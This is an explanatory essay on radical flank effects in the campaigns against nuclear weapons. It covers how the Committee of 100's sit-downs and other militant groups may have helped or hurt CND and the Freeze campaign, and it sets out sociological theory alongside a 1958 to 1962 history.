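# Radical flank effects in anti-nuclear civil disobedience: did the militants help or hurt the moderates?

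## Militants and moderates in the campaigns against nuclear weapons

The radical flank of a social movement is the part whose tactics or demands are more extreme than those of its main organisations. The moderates are the organisations that keep to lawful and conventional methods, or to more modest demands. Sociologists call the effect of radicals on moderates a positive radical flank effect when it helps the moderates and a negative one when it hurts them.

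The campaigns against nuclear weapons had both moderates and militants almost from the start. In Britain the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), the main anti-nuclear organisation since 1958, marched, held meetings and lobbied the Labour Party, while other groups sat down in the road, tried to walk on to air bases or cut through fences. In the United States the Freeze campaign of the early 1980s sought a mutual halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, while a few Catholic activists took hammers to the weapons themselves. Campaigners argued at the time, often bitterly, over whether the law-breakers helped or hurt the lawful organisations' chances of being heard. Campaigners for a pause in AI development now have much the same argument.

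### Terms

Civil disobedience is deliberate, usually nonviolent law-breaking as a form of protest. On the most widely accepted account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, it is public and conscientious, it aims to change a law or a government policy, and those who commit it accept the legal consequences to show their general respect for the law. On 29 April 1961, for example, police arrested 826 people at a sit-down in Parliament Square in London. The demonstrators did not object to the laws they broke, so philosophers would call their protest indirect civil disobedience. Rosa Parks practised the direct kind when she defied the bus segregation ordinance that she opposed. Some scholars prefer direct disobedience because an onlooker can see at once what the protest is about. An ordinary citizen can hardly disobey a decision to build a bomb, so anti-nuclear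 law-breaking has nearly always been indirect.

Direct action obstructs or disables the thing the protesters object to, instead of asking others to act. In December 1961 the Committee of 100, the British group behind the Parliament Square sit-down, planned to enter the air base at Wethersfield in Essex and sit on the runway so that aircraft could not take off. That was civil disobedience too, and campaigners often used "direct action" loosely for any illegal protest. The difference lies in how the organisers expect the act to work, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who led the Committee, had both ways in mind. Russell (2020), in *From the NS archive*, a piece that first appeared in February 1961, described law-breaking of this sort as "a means of propaganda", necessary because the press was growing used to CND and beginning to doubt its news value. He added, as a perhaps more important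 reason, that if everyone who disapproved of the government's policy joined in, they could make the policy impossible to carry out.

The authorities, much of the public and many scholars count property damage as violence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Other scholars accept it as nonviolent if it is minor and clearly related to the message, as when pacifists hammer on the nose cones of warheads, and a few put it in a category of its own. The Plowshares movement, which radical Catholics launched in the United States in 1980, used this disputed tactic. *Opposition to Nuclear Weapons up to 1990*, an annotated reading list from civilresistance.info, reports that its members attacked missiles and associated targets by hand, then publicised what they had done and accepted arrest. Advance notice would have allowed guards to stop them.

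Unilateralism is the demand that one's own country give up nuclear weapons whatever other countries do. CND's policy statement of February 1958, reproduced in Donnelly's *CND*, called on Britain to "renounce unconditionally the use or production of nuclear weapons". According to a short history in the New Statesman (2008), CND's leaders concentrated on the Labour Party because they believed that if they could persuade it to give up the idea of a British bomb, the example would shift attitudes worldwide and show the two superpowers the way.

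CND adopted this position only under pressure. Its first document, from January 1958, asked only that Britain, "pending negotiations", suspend patrol flights by nuclear bombers, end its hydrogen bomb tests, stop preparing missile bases and provide nuclear weapons to no other country. Peace News' *How it nearly went wrong for CND* (2018) says that the crowd at the first public meeting cheered speakers who went much further, and that the executive committee resisted for a time before giving way. *Peace News* is not a neutral source, since it campaigned for the change in an editorial that month. The moderates in the British movement therefore made a demand that most of the British public opposed. The American Freeze campaign was more cautious and asked the United States to do only what the Soviet Union would also have to do.

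### The two waves

Mass protest against nuclear weapons came in two waves, from about 1958 to 1964 and from about 1979 to 1987. Alarm at atmospheric nuclear tests fed the first. NATO's plan to station new American missiles in Western Europe set off the second, which involved many more people and spread more easily between countries.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1957 | British pacifists form the Direct Action Committee in response to Britain's hydrogen bomb tests |
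| February 1958 | CND holds its first public meeting in London; about 5,000 people come |
| Easter 1958 | Marchers walk 52 miles from London to the nuclear weapons research establishment at Aldermaston |
| October 1960 | Labour's conference votes for unilateralism; Russell launches the Committee of 100 |
| 1961 | The Committee holds its largest sit-downs; Labour's conference reverses the unilateralist vote |
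| 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty; support for CND begins to dwindle |
| December 1979 | NATO decides to deploy cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe |
| 1980 | Plowshares activists carry out their first action in the United States |
| 1981 | Protesters march from Cardiff to the air base at Greenham Common and set up a camp |
| 1982 | Labour adopts unilateralism again |
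| Autumn 1983 | About 300,000 people demonstrate in London; the first cruise missiles reach Greenham Common |
| December 1987 | The United States and the Soviet Union agree to scrap their intermediate-range missiles |

CND was the moderate centre of the first wave in Britain. Its chairman, Canon John Collins of St Paul's Cathedral, opposed unlawful protest, and its main public event was the Easter march, which drew 60,000 people in 1959 and 150,000 in both 1961 and 1962. The Direct Action Committee, a small pacifist group, was more radical. But it organised the first Aldermaston march, which CND supported only after some reluctance, and committee member Pat Arrowsmith became CND's assistant secretary soon afterwards, according to London Bubble's *Non-Violent Direct Action/ Civil Disobedience*.

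The Committee of 100 aimed to combine the Direct Action Committee's methods with CND's numbers. The idea came from a young American, Ralph Schoenman, who visited Russell in mid-1960. Russell had come to think the Direct Action Committee too concerned with "individual testimony", according to CND's online history, and mass law-breaking appealed to him more. A hundred people put their names to the new body, partly to discourage the police from singling out individuals, as MayDay Rooms' *Committee of 100* explains. Russell gave up the presidency of CND to lead it, but McMaster University's *Fused, Fizzing, and Ready to Go Off* records that he still appeared at CND events. Some people belonged to both wings, which makes it harder to say how one affected the other.

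In the second wave CND was again the main lawful organisation in Britain, and its national membership rose from 4,287 in 1979 to 50,000 in 1982. The women's peace camp at Greenham Common in Berkshire became the best-known militant group. Women lived outside the base, chained themselves to the fence and cut parts of it down, and some kept the camp going until 2000. By the second wave CND had dropped its old objection to civil disobedience. According to civilresistance.info, direct action was more widespread in the 1980s than twenty years earlier and less controversial inside the movement. In the United States the Freeze campaign was the moderate group and the Plowshares activists were the radicals.

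### Radical tactics and radical demands

A group can be radical in its demands or in its methods. At first, CND and the Committee of 100 differed only in method. For the Committee's opening protest in February 1961, Russell signed a declaration with the painter Augustus John, the clergyman Michael Scott and the critic Herbert Read. It is preserved in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, as *HC Deb 01 March 1961 vol 635 c134W* (1961). They demanded "the complete rejection by our country of nuclear weapons" and of all policies and alliances that depended on them. Except perhaps for the mention of alliances, this was CND's 1958 demand in angrier words. The declaration differed from CND's position in urging scientists and workers to refuse to work on the weapons and in announcing a campaign of civil disobedience.

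The Committee was therefore a radical flank only in its tactics, which makes the case unusually easy to interpret. If CND gained or lost through the Committee in 1961, law-breaking was the likely cause, because the Committee's programme was no more extreme than CND's. The shared demand also ruled out one way in which radicals sometimes help moderates. A government that wants to quieten militants may grant something milder to the moderates, but CND was not asking for anything milder.

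The case became harder to interpret over time. The Committee of 100's *Against all Bombs*, a leaflet in Russian and English, described the group as based in "rank-and-file action, not in politicians' manoeuvres" and ended by calling on the workers of the world to unite. In April 1963 some of the Committee's supporters reissued two essays from the journal Anarchy as a pamphlet. Its publisher argued in the preface that anyone who took part in nonviolent action at Wethersfield contradicted himself if he then went home and voted for parliamentary action. CND, which had placed its hopes in the Labour Party, could not accept that argument. From about 1962, then, a voter who disliked the Committee may have disliked its politics as much as its sit-downs.

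In other pairs, the militants differed from the moderates in both methods and aims from the outset. The Plowshares activists used more radical methods than the Freeze campaign and also rejected nuclear weapons altogether, so either difference could explain any effect they had on the campaign. The Greenham Common campers shared CND's opposition to cruise missiles, but their camp was women-only, and many of them held radical feminist views that were not part of CND's programme.

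### Five measures of help or harm

Militants can help moderates in one respect and hurt them in another, which is why people who looked at the same events have reached opposite conclusions. Five measures separate these effects.

Most people who ask whether militants helped or hurt the moderates have public support in mind. Opinion polls are the usual evidence, but they need careful interpretation because British pollsters asked about unilateral disarmament more often than about CND. Someone may agree with an organisation's aim but distrust the organisation, or the reverse.

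Members and money are easier to count, at least for the 1980s. They are harder to count for the first wave because CND had no formal membership until 1966 and no national membership until 1967, so historians rely on donations and the size of marches. The Committee of 100 received more donations in its first year than CND had in its own first year. The Committee may have found new donors for the cause or attracted people who would otherwise have given to CND, but historians cannot tell which from the totals alone.

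The moderates' access to parties and officials mattered a great deal to CND, which had staked its strategy on Labour. In September 1960 Russell told Collins that he planned to support direct action in a speech at a rally in Trafalgar Square. According to CND, colleagues dissuaded him because it might damage the vote on unilateralism at Labour's conference the following month. He kept quiet and the vote went CND's way. The episode is good evidence that campaigners feared that supporting direct action would hurt their cause, but it cannot show that it would have.

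The measures of unity within the movement are open quarrels, resignations and the time organisers spend on one another instead of on the government. The moderates' judgement of unity changed between 1961 and 1964. CND's conference in March 1961 kept to legal methods but congratulated the law-breakers, and described the different forms of protest as "three techniques in a united attack" on preparations for nuclear war. When Collins resigned in 1964, he weighed "the dissensions, the quarrels and the disruption of unity" against whatever good the Committee had done. CND's history of the period includes both statements. Collins had taken part in the quarrel, and he and Russell disliked each other.

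The treatment of the moderates by police and courts is the last measure and the hardest to interpret. Militants may provoke bans and surveillance that affect people who have broken no law, or they may draw the authorities' hostility to themselves and leave the lawful marchers looking respectable. Harsh policing can also bring out more protesters. When the police banned a London sit-down in September 1961, the crowd grew because some people came to defend the right to protest. Official hostility to moderates does not always result from militancy. MI5, the British security service, watched CND for years because it suspected communist influence, a suspicion that did not depend on civil disobedience.

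The list leaves out press coverage, although Russell gave it as his first reason, because coverage is a means rather than an outcome. A front-page story helps CND if it attracts members or sympathy and hurts CND if it drives them away, and either result will show up under one of the five.

Each measure also needs a comparison with what would have happened without the militants, which cannot be observed. CND's support fell after 1963, following the sit-downs, but the decline may have had other causes. The test ban treaty had met one of CND's demands, and a poll six months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 found public concern about nuclear weapons at its lowest since 1957.

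### Why weapons policy is a separate question

The five measures don't cover whether the campaigns changed what governments did with their weapons. Britain has kept nuclear weapons throughout, so if unilateral disarmament is the test, both the marchers and the law-breakers failed, and this doesn't show whether one held the other back.

Partial successes are also hard to attribute to protest. civilresistance.info says only that the 1963 treaty "could be interpreted as a success for the movement". Governments had their own reasons for signing it, and even when protest influenced ministers, someone else could have the final decision. According to CND's account of the Cabinet's papers, the British Cabinet noted in July 1960 that there would be "considerable political difficulty" in winning public support for an American Polaris submarine base at Holy Loch in Scotland, and decided to seek a promise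 of joint decision in an emergency. The Americans refused, and the base went ahead.

Support for the moderates and progress on disarmament can even move in opposite directions. CND grew more than tenfold between 1979 and 1982, but the cruise missiles still arrived on schedule in 1983. They were removed under the 1987 INF Treaty, after Labour had lost two general elections on a unilateralist platform.

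## How a militant wing could help or hurt its moderate neighbours

Jo Freeman, an American political scientist and feminist, introduced the term "radical flank" in her 1975 book *The Politics of Women's Liberation*. She applied it to the lesbian and socialist feminist groups whose aims went beyond those of most of the women's movement. She argued that these groups could make other feminists look respectable by comparison. According to Chenoweth and Schock (2017), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, Freeman also held that the radicals pushed mainstream groups to do more than they would have chosen to, and strengthened the bargaining position of reform organisations such as the National Organization for Women.

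Freeman (1978) took the point further in the feminist magazine *Chrysalis*. She wrote that movements thrive when they contain many groups with distinct styles, "with pressure coming from one and conciliation from another", and no group has to answer for the others. Her evidence came from the two American party conventions of 1976, which she covered as a journalist. At the Democratic convention, a women's coalition negotiated inside the party while NOW led the pressure from outside. The coalition wanted a rule that every delegation from 1980 on be half women. A count beforehand showed that the rule would lose on the convention floor, but Jimmy Carter's campaign wanted to avoid a public dispute and agreed to a compromise. At the Republican convention, five friends with connections in President Ford's campaign ran the women's task force, NOW left when asked, and the task force fought only for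 an issue that Ford already supported. Freeman attributed the difference partly to the lack of outside pressure. Other differences between the parties could also explain it. She noted, for example, that the Republicans disliked anything that resembled a special interest group.

Whether a group counts as radical depends on which groups it is compared with and who is judging. NOW, for example, is the mainstream organisation in Freeman's book and the outside pressure group in her article. Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term "radical flank effect" in the 1980s and separated its positive and negative forms, made this part of the definition. His encyclopedia entry, *Radical Flank Effects*, describes a process involving radicals, moderates and outside audiences, who decide how legitimate each group's aims, rhetoric and tactics are. In 1960, CND was the moderate wing of the movement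 to a pacifist but the radical flank to a Labour politician who wanted disarmament by negotiation.

Haines developed the idea of radical flank effects to examine whether Black militants had, as many people believed, done the American civil rights movement more harm than good by provoking a backlash among whites. In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, published in 1988, he argued that the militants had helped on balance. His main measure was moderate organisations' outside funding, which rose as the radicals emerged. The sociologist J. Craig Jenkins, in a comment on the publisher's page, concluded from the book that radicals may cause a backlash and still open the way for change by putting pressure on elites. The public can therefore turn against a movement while officials become more open to its demands. Each of the mechanisms below affects only one or two of the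 audiences that matter to moderates.

### Ways of helping

A militant wing can make moderates look more reasonable by contrast. Someone who hears only about a protest march may think marching rather extreme, but the march looks mild once they have read about people sitting down in the road and going to prison. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, set out how this leads to support. Most people think of themselves as reasonable and identify with groups that seem like themselves, so they identify more with a group that now looks more reasonable, and therefore support it more. Simpson and colleagues also suggest a route through conformity, in which people who assume that everyone else dislikes the militants may infer that everyone else prefers the moderates, and go along with the supposed majority.

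Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *The Radical Flank* that the comparison would also hurt the militants, because a violent group would look worse beside a peaceful one than in a wholly violent movement. They also expected people who already sympathised with the cause to react most. They defined support as willingness to join a protest, give money or share posts, and an opponent would do none of these whatever the protesters' tactics. If that is right, contrast with militants would be more likely to increase CND's marches and donations than to change a general election. Both teams ran experiments to test their predictions.

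Militants can also help by drawing attention to the issue, as Russell hoped the Committee of 100 would. Some people who hear about the bomb through news of arrests want to act without risking prison, so they join the lawful organisation. This can fail if the news dwells on the law-breaking. Chenoweth and Schock cite research by Omar Wasow on American protests of the 1960s and 1970s, in which violent protest led more survey respondents to name "law and order" as the country's greatest priority, while nonviolent protest led more to name civil rights. Anti-nuclear sit-downs were nonviolent but illegal, so his result does not show whether they drew attention to the bomb or to the law-breaking.

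Publicity is also limited, and one part of a movement can take it from another. Kretschmer (2025), in *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements*, gives the example of Mobilization for Survival, an American coalition that older peace groups formed in 1977 to oppose nuclear weapons. Local environmental groups attracted far more media coverage and turned the coalition towards opposing nuclear power as well.

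Officials may deal with the moderates to avoid dealing with the radicals. Devashree Gupta worked out the conditions for this in a 2002 paper, and Rooney (2024), in *Harmony in Discord*, a bachelor's thesis on the civil rights movement, summarises them:

- The movement contains rival groups. A single organisation leaves officials nobody to favour over anybody else.
- Officials recognise the difference between the groups.
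- The moderates can set themselves apart from the radicals, and are willing to.
- Officials feel vulnerable.
- The concession is cheap enough.

Governments prefer to concede nothing, because concessions cost money and can lose votes. A government will ignore or suppress the whole movement if it feels able to, and will bargain only if it feels it can do neither. It will then choose to bargain with the moderates, because a deal with them strengthens its position. Chenoweth and Schock mention the American labour movement, whose demands for collective bargaining and an eight-hour day became negotiable only after more radical socialist organisations had mobilised.

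The last condition was hard to meet in Britain because CND wanted the country to give up the bomb entirely. Ministers who wanted to calm the protests could more easily have offered CND a hearing, permission for its marches or progress towards a test ban, so any effect of this kind would probably have been small and procedural. The American Freeze campaign asked for something a government could grant in part, so officials had more room to compromise.

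Money may move to the safer group for similar reasons. A church, trade union or foundation that becomes convinced a cause is urgent will hesitate to fund law-breaking, but it can give to a lawful organisation with much the same aims. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, Morgan's (1990) review of Haines's book, lists the sources of outside income that Haines counted: individuals, churches, unions, foundations, corporations, social clubs and the government.

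In the literature, Chenoweth and Schock found two more ways militants might help moderates. Armed groups have sometimes protected unarmed ones from attack, though this has no parallel in the anti-nuclear campaigns. Militants may also pass on a culture of defiance that makes the moderates easier to mobilise. CND's change of mind about civil disobedience between the 1960s and the 1980s could be an example, although other things also changed over those twenty years.

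### Ways of harming

Assimilation has the opposite effect to contrast. People hear that some anti-nuclear protesters have broken the law, associate lawbreaking with the whole movement, and think worse of the lawful protesters. Simpson and colleagues call this "guilt by association". They suspect that people who hear about both groups together are likely to compare them, while people who hear about them at different times may blend what they remember about the radicals into their picture of the moderates. Newspaper readers in 1961 would often have read about CND and the Committee of 100 weeks apart. The two organisations also made the same demand, and Russell had been president of CND before he led the Committee, so readers could easily have confused them.

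If the police do not distinguish between militants and moderates, repression can fall on both. According to writers on nonviolent resistance, the public often turns against police who attack plainly peaceful people, a reaction these writers call backfire. They add that violence elsewhere in the movement weakens this reaction, because the authorities can more plausibly present their response as a defence of order. Repression of the anti-nuclear campaigns could therefore have helped or hurt the moderates. The ban on the London sit-down of September 1961 brought out more people, as backfire would predict.

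The moderates may lose volunteers and leaders to the new group. Freeman explains that movements cannot pay most of their members, who stay because they believe in the goal or enjoy taking part with others. The more remote the goal, the more a movement depends on that enjoyment. Nuclear disarmament was a remote goal, and stuffing envelopes for a lobbying campaign is dull. On this reasoning, a group that offered danger and close companionship would attract the most energetic members first, and the lawful organisation would lose more working capacity than the drop in its membership would suggest.

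Kretschmer agrees that groups in the same movement compete for members, money, publicity and access to powerful people. But she doubts that a split always hurts, though it is more dangerous when the movement is shrinking. In good times there are enough resources to support new groups without depriving the old ones, and a greater variety of groups gives people more ways to take part, including people who would never have joined the original organisation.

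Freeman observed that when a group's members do not trust each other, they spend so much energy persuading one another that little remains for action. Kretschmer describes this happening in the American campaigns of the 1980s. The moderates lobbied politely for gradual cuts in weapons spending because they wanted to keep elected officials receptive. The radicals wanted to change the whole conduct of war and defence spending, and some of them broke into secure areas to pour their own blood on weapons and strike them with hammers. As the two wings fought for control, progress stalled and distrust grew.

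Assimilation can happen by accident when people are not paying much attention, but opponents can also promote it on purpose to discredit the moderates. Simpson and colleagues note that leaders of a counter-movement may reduce the moderates' support by linking them to the radicals, which could cancel a contrast effect. Chenoweth and Schock add that governments have labelled nonviolent movements violent or terrorist, and have used agents provocateurs to start violence. The association can hurt moderates even if the public doesn't believe they break the law, because a CND spokesman has less time to talk about missiles if interviewers keep asking him about trespass.

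### What each would leave in the records

These mechanisms predict different traces, though other causes could leave many of the same ones.

| Mechanism | Evidence one would expect | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Polls in which approval of the moderates rises after a militant action while approval of the militants falls | The moderates improved their own message |
| Attention | Polls in which more people name nuclear weapons as a leading problem; membership rolls that grow within weeks | An international crisis at the same time |
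| Officials prefer the moderates | Official papers that mention the militants as a reason to meet the moderates or concede something | Ministers wanted the concession anyway |
| Money moves to the safer group | Accounts in which gifts from institutions to the moderates rise after militant actions | General growth in concern about the issue |
| Assimilation | Polls in which approval of both groups falls together, or people credit the moderates with the militants' acts | The public dislikes the demand that both groups make |
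| Repression of everyone | Official papers that cite the militants as grounds to ban or watch lawful groups | Suspicion that began before the militants did |
| Loss of volunteers and leaders | Membership rolls and minutes that show active members leaving for the militant group | Tired members who would have left anyway |
| Internal quarrels | Minutes taken up with the militants; resignation letters that blame them | A decline that brought old disagreements into the open |
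| Use by opponents | Speeches, editorials and party briefings that name the two groups together | Opponents who had other lines of attack ready |

A minister's note or a resignation letter is better evidence of a mechanism than a poll because the writer gives a reason, though not always the real one. A poll usually shows only the net effect of everything that happened between two dates. Chenoweth and Schock point out that militants may help and harm the same campaign at once, or help one campaign and harm another, leaving a net effect near zero.

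### When contrast outweighs assimilation

An illustration with invented numbers shows how the two effects on public opinion combine. Suppose that everyone hears about a militant action. Among people who can tell the two groups apart, approval of the moderates rises by *g* percentage points. Among people who lump the groups together, it falls by *l* points. If *s* is the share of the public who tell them apart, the overall change is

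*s* × *g* − (1 − *s*) × *l*.

The moderates gain only if this is above zero, which means that *s* must exceed *l* / (*g* + *l*).

Suppose *g* is 4 and *l* is 8. The threshold is then 8/12, or two thirds. If 60% of people tell the groups apart, the moderates gain 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points from them and lose 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 points from the rest, a net loss of 0.8 points. At 70%, they would have a net gain of 0.4 points. If *g* and *l* were equal, the moderates would need only a majority who could tell the groups apart.

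A poll of a thousand people has a sampling error of about plus or minus three points, so it would not detect a loss of 0.8. The pollster might report no change even though everyone in the example belonged to a group whose opinion had moved by at least four points. Asking whether people could tell the two organisations apart would be more informative. People who never hear about the action make any overall change smaller, but they do not alter the threshold, which then applies to the share among people who did hear.

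The calculation covers only public opinion. If a militant action lowered CND's approval by 0.8 points and brought in five thousand new members, its leaders could not use the calculation to judge whether the action had helped overall.

### Which came first

Militants and moderates affect each other, so the order of events can mislead. When a radical group exists beside a flourishing moderate one, the radicals may have helped the moderates, but the moderates' success may also have produced the radicals. Simpson and colleagues describe activists who see a moderate group taking a growing share of public attention and turn to extreme tactics as a last attempt to be noticed.

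Failure can also produce radicals. In Gupta's account, as Rooney reports it, some activists respond to a fall in support by softening their demands to keep a mass following, while others become more extreme. Someone who looked at the movement later would find a radical group beside a weak moderate one and might blame the radicals for the weakness.

Both stories fit the Committee of 100. Russell launched it in the month when CND won the vote at Labour's conference, partly because he believed the press was losing interest in CND. This timing affects any comparison of CND before and after the launch. An organisation at its peak will probably decline whatever its neighbours do, so a radical group will tend to look harmful if it appears at the peak and helpful if it appears at a low point.

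It is similarly unclear whether quarrels cause a movement's decline. Kretschmer cites Maguire's study of the British anti-nuclear movement, which found that activists had disagreed fundamentally about policy and strategy from the beginning, and that their disagreements became much more visible when the movement declined. Victory can also start a decline, because people who cared only about the resolved issue leave and those who remain have to agree on a new goal. In this way, the test ban treaty of 1963 could have reduced CND's numbers and sharpened its internal disputes without one causing the other.

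Outside events can also make both wings grow at once. NATO's missile decision of December 1979 gave some people a reason to join CND and others a reason to camp outside an air base, so a correlation between the two wings' growth would be weak evidence that one helped the other.

Experimenters can avoid these problems by randomly choosing who reads about a radical group. Historians have to rely on dating events closely and on the reasons people gave at the time. They also choose which movements to study, and Chenoweth and Schock think this has distorted the literature. Most studies that found positive effects examined a single movement, often an American one seeking reform within a democracy. Some also counted funding or publicity as success, though a movement can gain both and still fail to get what it wants.

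### Disowning or embracing the radicals

Moderates can try to influence which mechanism prevails. In Gupta's account, they can set themselves apart by condemning the radicals in public or by working through established channels such as lobbying and elections. If officials judge this signal to be faint, they can hold the moderates responsible for what the radicals do. In the example above, if a condemnation meant that 70% of people could tell the groups apart instead of 60%, a small loss would become a small gain.

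*Are You One of Those Women?* (McCammon, Bergner and Arch, 2015) describes how distance seems to have worked for moderates in the Texas women's movement, which was seeking an Equal Legal Rights Amendment between the late 1950s and the early 1970s. Moderates publicly distanced themselves from the radicals, which gave them openings to appeal to political leaders, and the conflict inside the movement helped the activists reach their goal. This is one successful campaign, for a change that state politicians could grant. Chenoweth and Schock also cite Rohlinger's study of the American anti-abortion movement, in which moderates could benefit from more extreme groups' rhetoric but had to distance themselves once those groups used violence.

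Rooney notes that moderates hesitate to disown militants because doing so may lose support for the whole movement. Some of the moderates' own members admire the militants and may resign in protest, and a public condemnation gives reporters a story about a quarrel and opponents a quotation to use. Embracing the militants keeps the peace within the movement but makes the groups harder to tell apart.

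Gupta modelled the choice as a simple game. The moderates decide whether to set themselves apart from the militants, and then the officials decide whether to concede. If they refuse, the result depends on how strong they are.

| | Officials concede | Strong officials refuse | Weak officials refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderates set themselves apart | Moderates gain, radicals lose | Whole movement loses | Radicals gain, moderates lose |
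| Moderates stay close to the radicals | Whole movement gains | Whole movement loses | Whole movement gains |

Gupta uses "positive radical flank effect" only for the top left outcome, where the radicals lose, which is narrower than the usual sense.

In each column of the table, the moderates do at least as well by staying close to the radicals as by distancing themselves. Distance helps them only if it makes officials more likely to concede. It could do that by making the concession less embarrassing, since ministers could say that they had dealt with responsible people and given nothing to law-breakers. If the government will refuse in any case, moderates who distance themselves lose allies without gaining anything.

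The model treats the officials as one body, but CND faced a Conservative government and a Labour opposition. In the model, the moderates must also choose one course or the other. CND's March 1961 conference took both, and Labour politicians could read its statement as a promise to stay within the law or as an endorsement of the sit-downs, depending on which half they quoted.

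## The Committee of 100 and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, 1960 to 1964

### Collins's plan and the Direct Action Committee

Canon Collins modelled CND on the National Campaign for the Abolition of Capital Punishment, whose steering committee he sat on from 1955 to 1957. It was a small group of well-known people who lobbied and sought publicity until the government passed an act limiting the use of the death penalty. They then closed the campaign down to wait for a new government. Milan Rai, the editor of Peace News, writes in an essay on ZNetwork that Collins wanted CND to be the same sort of committee, with Labour's defence policy as its target, so he needed trade union leaders and Labour politicians to find it respectable. He thought that identifying CND with law-breaking would, in words quoted by Peace News, "alienate its potential supporters, not only in the Labour movement but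 outside it".

The Direct Action Committee gave Collins reason to worry before the Committee of 100 existed. *If at first you don't succeed* (Bulkeley, Goodwin and colleagues, 1981), a history written for a Trotskyist journal, reports that the Direct Action Committee had twelve members and, by its own estimate, 1,600 active supporters who could travel to London and back in a day. On 6 December 1958, 46 members and supporters entered a rocket site at North Pickenham in Norfolk, where building workers attacked them. One national newspaper confused the two organisations and accused CND of sabotage. Collins replied that CND favoured neither civil disobedience nor sabotage while democratic means were open to it. His statement angered many campaigners, partly because nobody had sabotaged anything. CND's executive decided at its next meeting that, as far as possible, it would neither publicly repudiate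 such actions nor associate itself with them.

CND therefore suffered twice from an action it had not organised, first through the newspaper's mistake, which is the simplest form of assimilation, and then through a row among its own supporters over the attempt to correct it.

Those supporters supported law-breaking more than their leaders did. At CND's first annual conference, in March 1959, Pat Arrowsmith proposed a motion in favour of civil disobedience. Peggy Duff, CND's organising secretary, thought a majority would probably support it. The whole executive threatened to resign, and the motion was defeated by 109 votes to 77. A year later the conference accepted that CND members could take part in direct action.

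The two groups also found a way to work side by side. In January 1960 the Direct Action Committee planned a sit-down at the Harrington missile base in Northamptonshire. Beforehand, courts jailed several of its organisers for two months for refusing to promise to keep the peace. Bulkeley and colleagues say the sentences aroused so much support that CND had to respond. Collins led a lawful march past the base while the others sat down, and police arrested 82 people. Onlookers could see who was breaking the law and who was not. CND was growing quickly throughout this period, so a small militant group did it no visible harm, though the group may have been too small to have much effect either way.

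### Russell's resignation

Bertrand Russell had supported both organisations since 1958. By the summer of 1960, his biographer writes in a passage quoted by CND, he felt that the campaign under Collins was becoming "little more than a whisper in the parish magazine". He said he had no principle for or against civil disobedience, and that whether to use it was "purely a practical question". He planned to launch the Committee of 100 after Labour's conference had, he hoped, voted for unilateralism. On paper this was a division of labour, with CND persuading the party and the Committee then using mass law-breaking to win over the wider public.

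Russell was president of CND, but he did not tell Collins, its chairman, about the Committee of 100. Collins heard about it from the publisher Victor Gollancz, who had been invited to join. *Tremble, Dammit!* (Greer, 1963), a hostile history of the movement in the Spectator, reports that another invitation went by mistake to John Connell, a Conservative military historian, who gave it to the press. The Evening Standard published the story on 28 September, just before the Labour conference met at Scarborough. Collins called the new committee "the greatest possible mistake" because he thought CND was making good progress by lawful means. CND's leaders rebuked Russell, and he resigned as president on 24 October, two days after the Committee's first meeting.

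Russell's colleagues had feared that talk of direct action would damage the Scarborough vote. The unilateralists won despite the leak, but this is weak evidence that the fear was unfounded. The big unions had settled their positions at their own conferences months earlier, so a newspaper story in the last week could have changed few votes.

Collins and Russell never repaired the breach. In November 1961 two protesters held a sit-down in Russell's house to make the two men settle their differences, according to Skelhorn's *Chronology*, an activist's list of events. The list is useful for small actions, though some of its figures differ from those in other accounts.

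### The sit-downs

The Committee would act only when enough people had pledged in writing to break the law. It asked for 2,000 pledges before its first demonstration and got them. The table lists its main actions in London and some elsewhere.

| Date | Place | People taking part | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 February 1961 | Ministry of Defence, London | Between 1,200 and 4,000 sitting | None |
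| 29 April 1961 | Parliament Square and Whitehall | About 10,000 marching, over 2,000 sitting | 826 or 862 |
| 17 September 1961 | Trafalgar Square | Over 12,000 | 1,314 |
| 16 and 17 September 1961 | Holy Loch, Scotland | No reliable figure | 351 |
| 9 December 1961 | Wethersfield, Ruislip, other bases and several cities | About 2,200 sitting; 6,000 to 7,000 in all | About 850 |
| 24 March 1962 | Parliament Square | 1,172 sitting | 1,172 |
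| 9 and 10 June 1962 | Holy Loch | About 500 of an expected 1,000 | 142 |
| 9 September 1962 | Air Ministry, London | Cancelled with 3,900 pledges out of 7,000 | None |

Some of these figures are disputed. Bulkeley and colleagues count 1,200 people sitting in February and another 3,000 on a supporting march. Other writers give about 4,000 sitting, probably by adding the two together. For April, Harris, Kincaid and colleagues (1962), in *Labour and the Bomb*, give 826 arrests, while Rai and Bulkeley and colleagues give 862. Since the two numbers contain the same digits, one is probably a copying error. Harris and colleagues were young socialists active in the movement and wrote the year after the event, which is a slight reason to prefer 826.

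The police made the Committee famous. After they left everybody alone at the February sit-down, Russell complained, "We do not want forever to be tolerated by the police." At the April sit-down, they arrested more than 800 people. Before the September demonstration, they arrested more than thirty of the Committee's leaders for inciting civil disobedience. A magistrate sentenced Russell, who was 89, to two months in prison, then cut the term to a week on medical grounds. The authorities also banned the meeting in Trafalgar Square, but over 12,000 people came. Late that night, after the reporters had gone home, police beat many of the few hundred who remained, according to Bulkeley and colleagues.

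The Committee then changed its method. Fifty-one new members replaced founders who had drifted away, including writers and actors who had done little more than lend their names. Experienced activists from the old Direct Action Committee wanted to move from winning publicity to obstructing the weapons, so the Committee chose military bases for its December protests. It called for 50,000 people at Wethersfield, but about 600 sat down there, facing 5,000 air force personnel and 900 police behind a new fence.

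Harris and colleagues saw that the Committee had confused two aims, winning publicity and immobilising bases. Its demonstrations won publicity even with modest numbers, but it had no hope of immobilising a base without far wider support, and would disillusion its own followers by pretending otherwise. They also thought it unwise to announce targets, since anything short of complete success then counted as failure. In September 1962, for example, the Committee had nearly twice as many pledges as it had needed for its first sit-down, but it cancelled the planned action because it had asked for 7,000. Two weeks later it held a legal rally, which about 2,000 people attended.

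### The Wethersfield trial and the Spies for Peace

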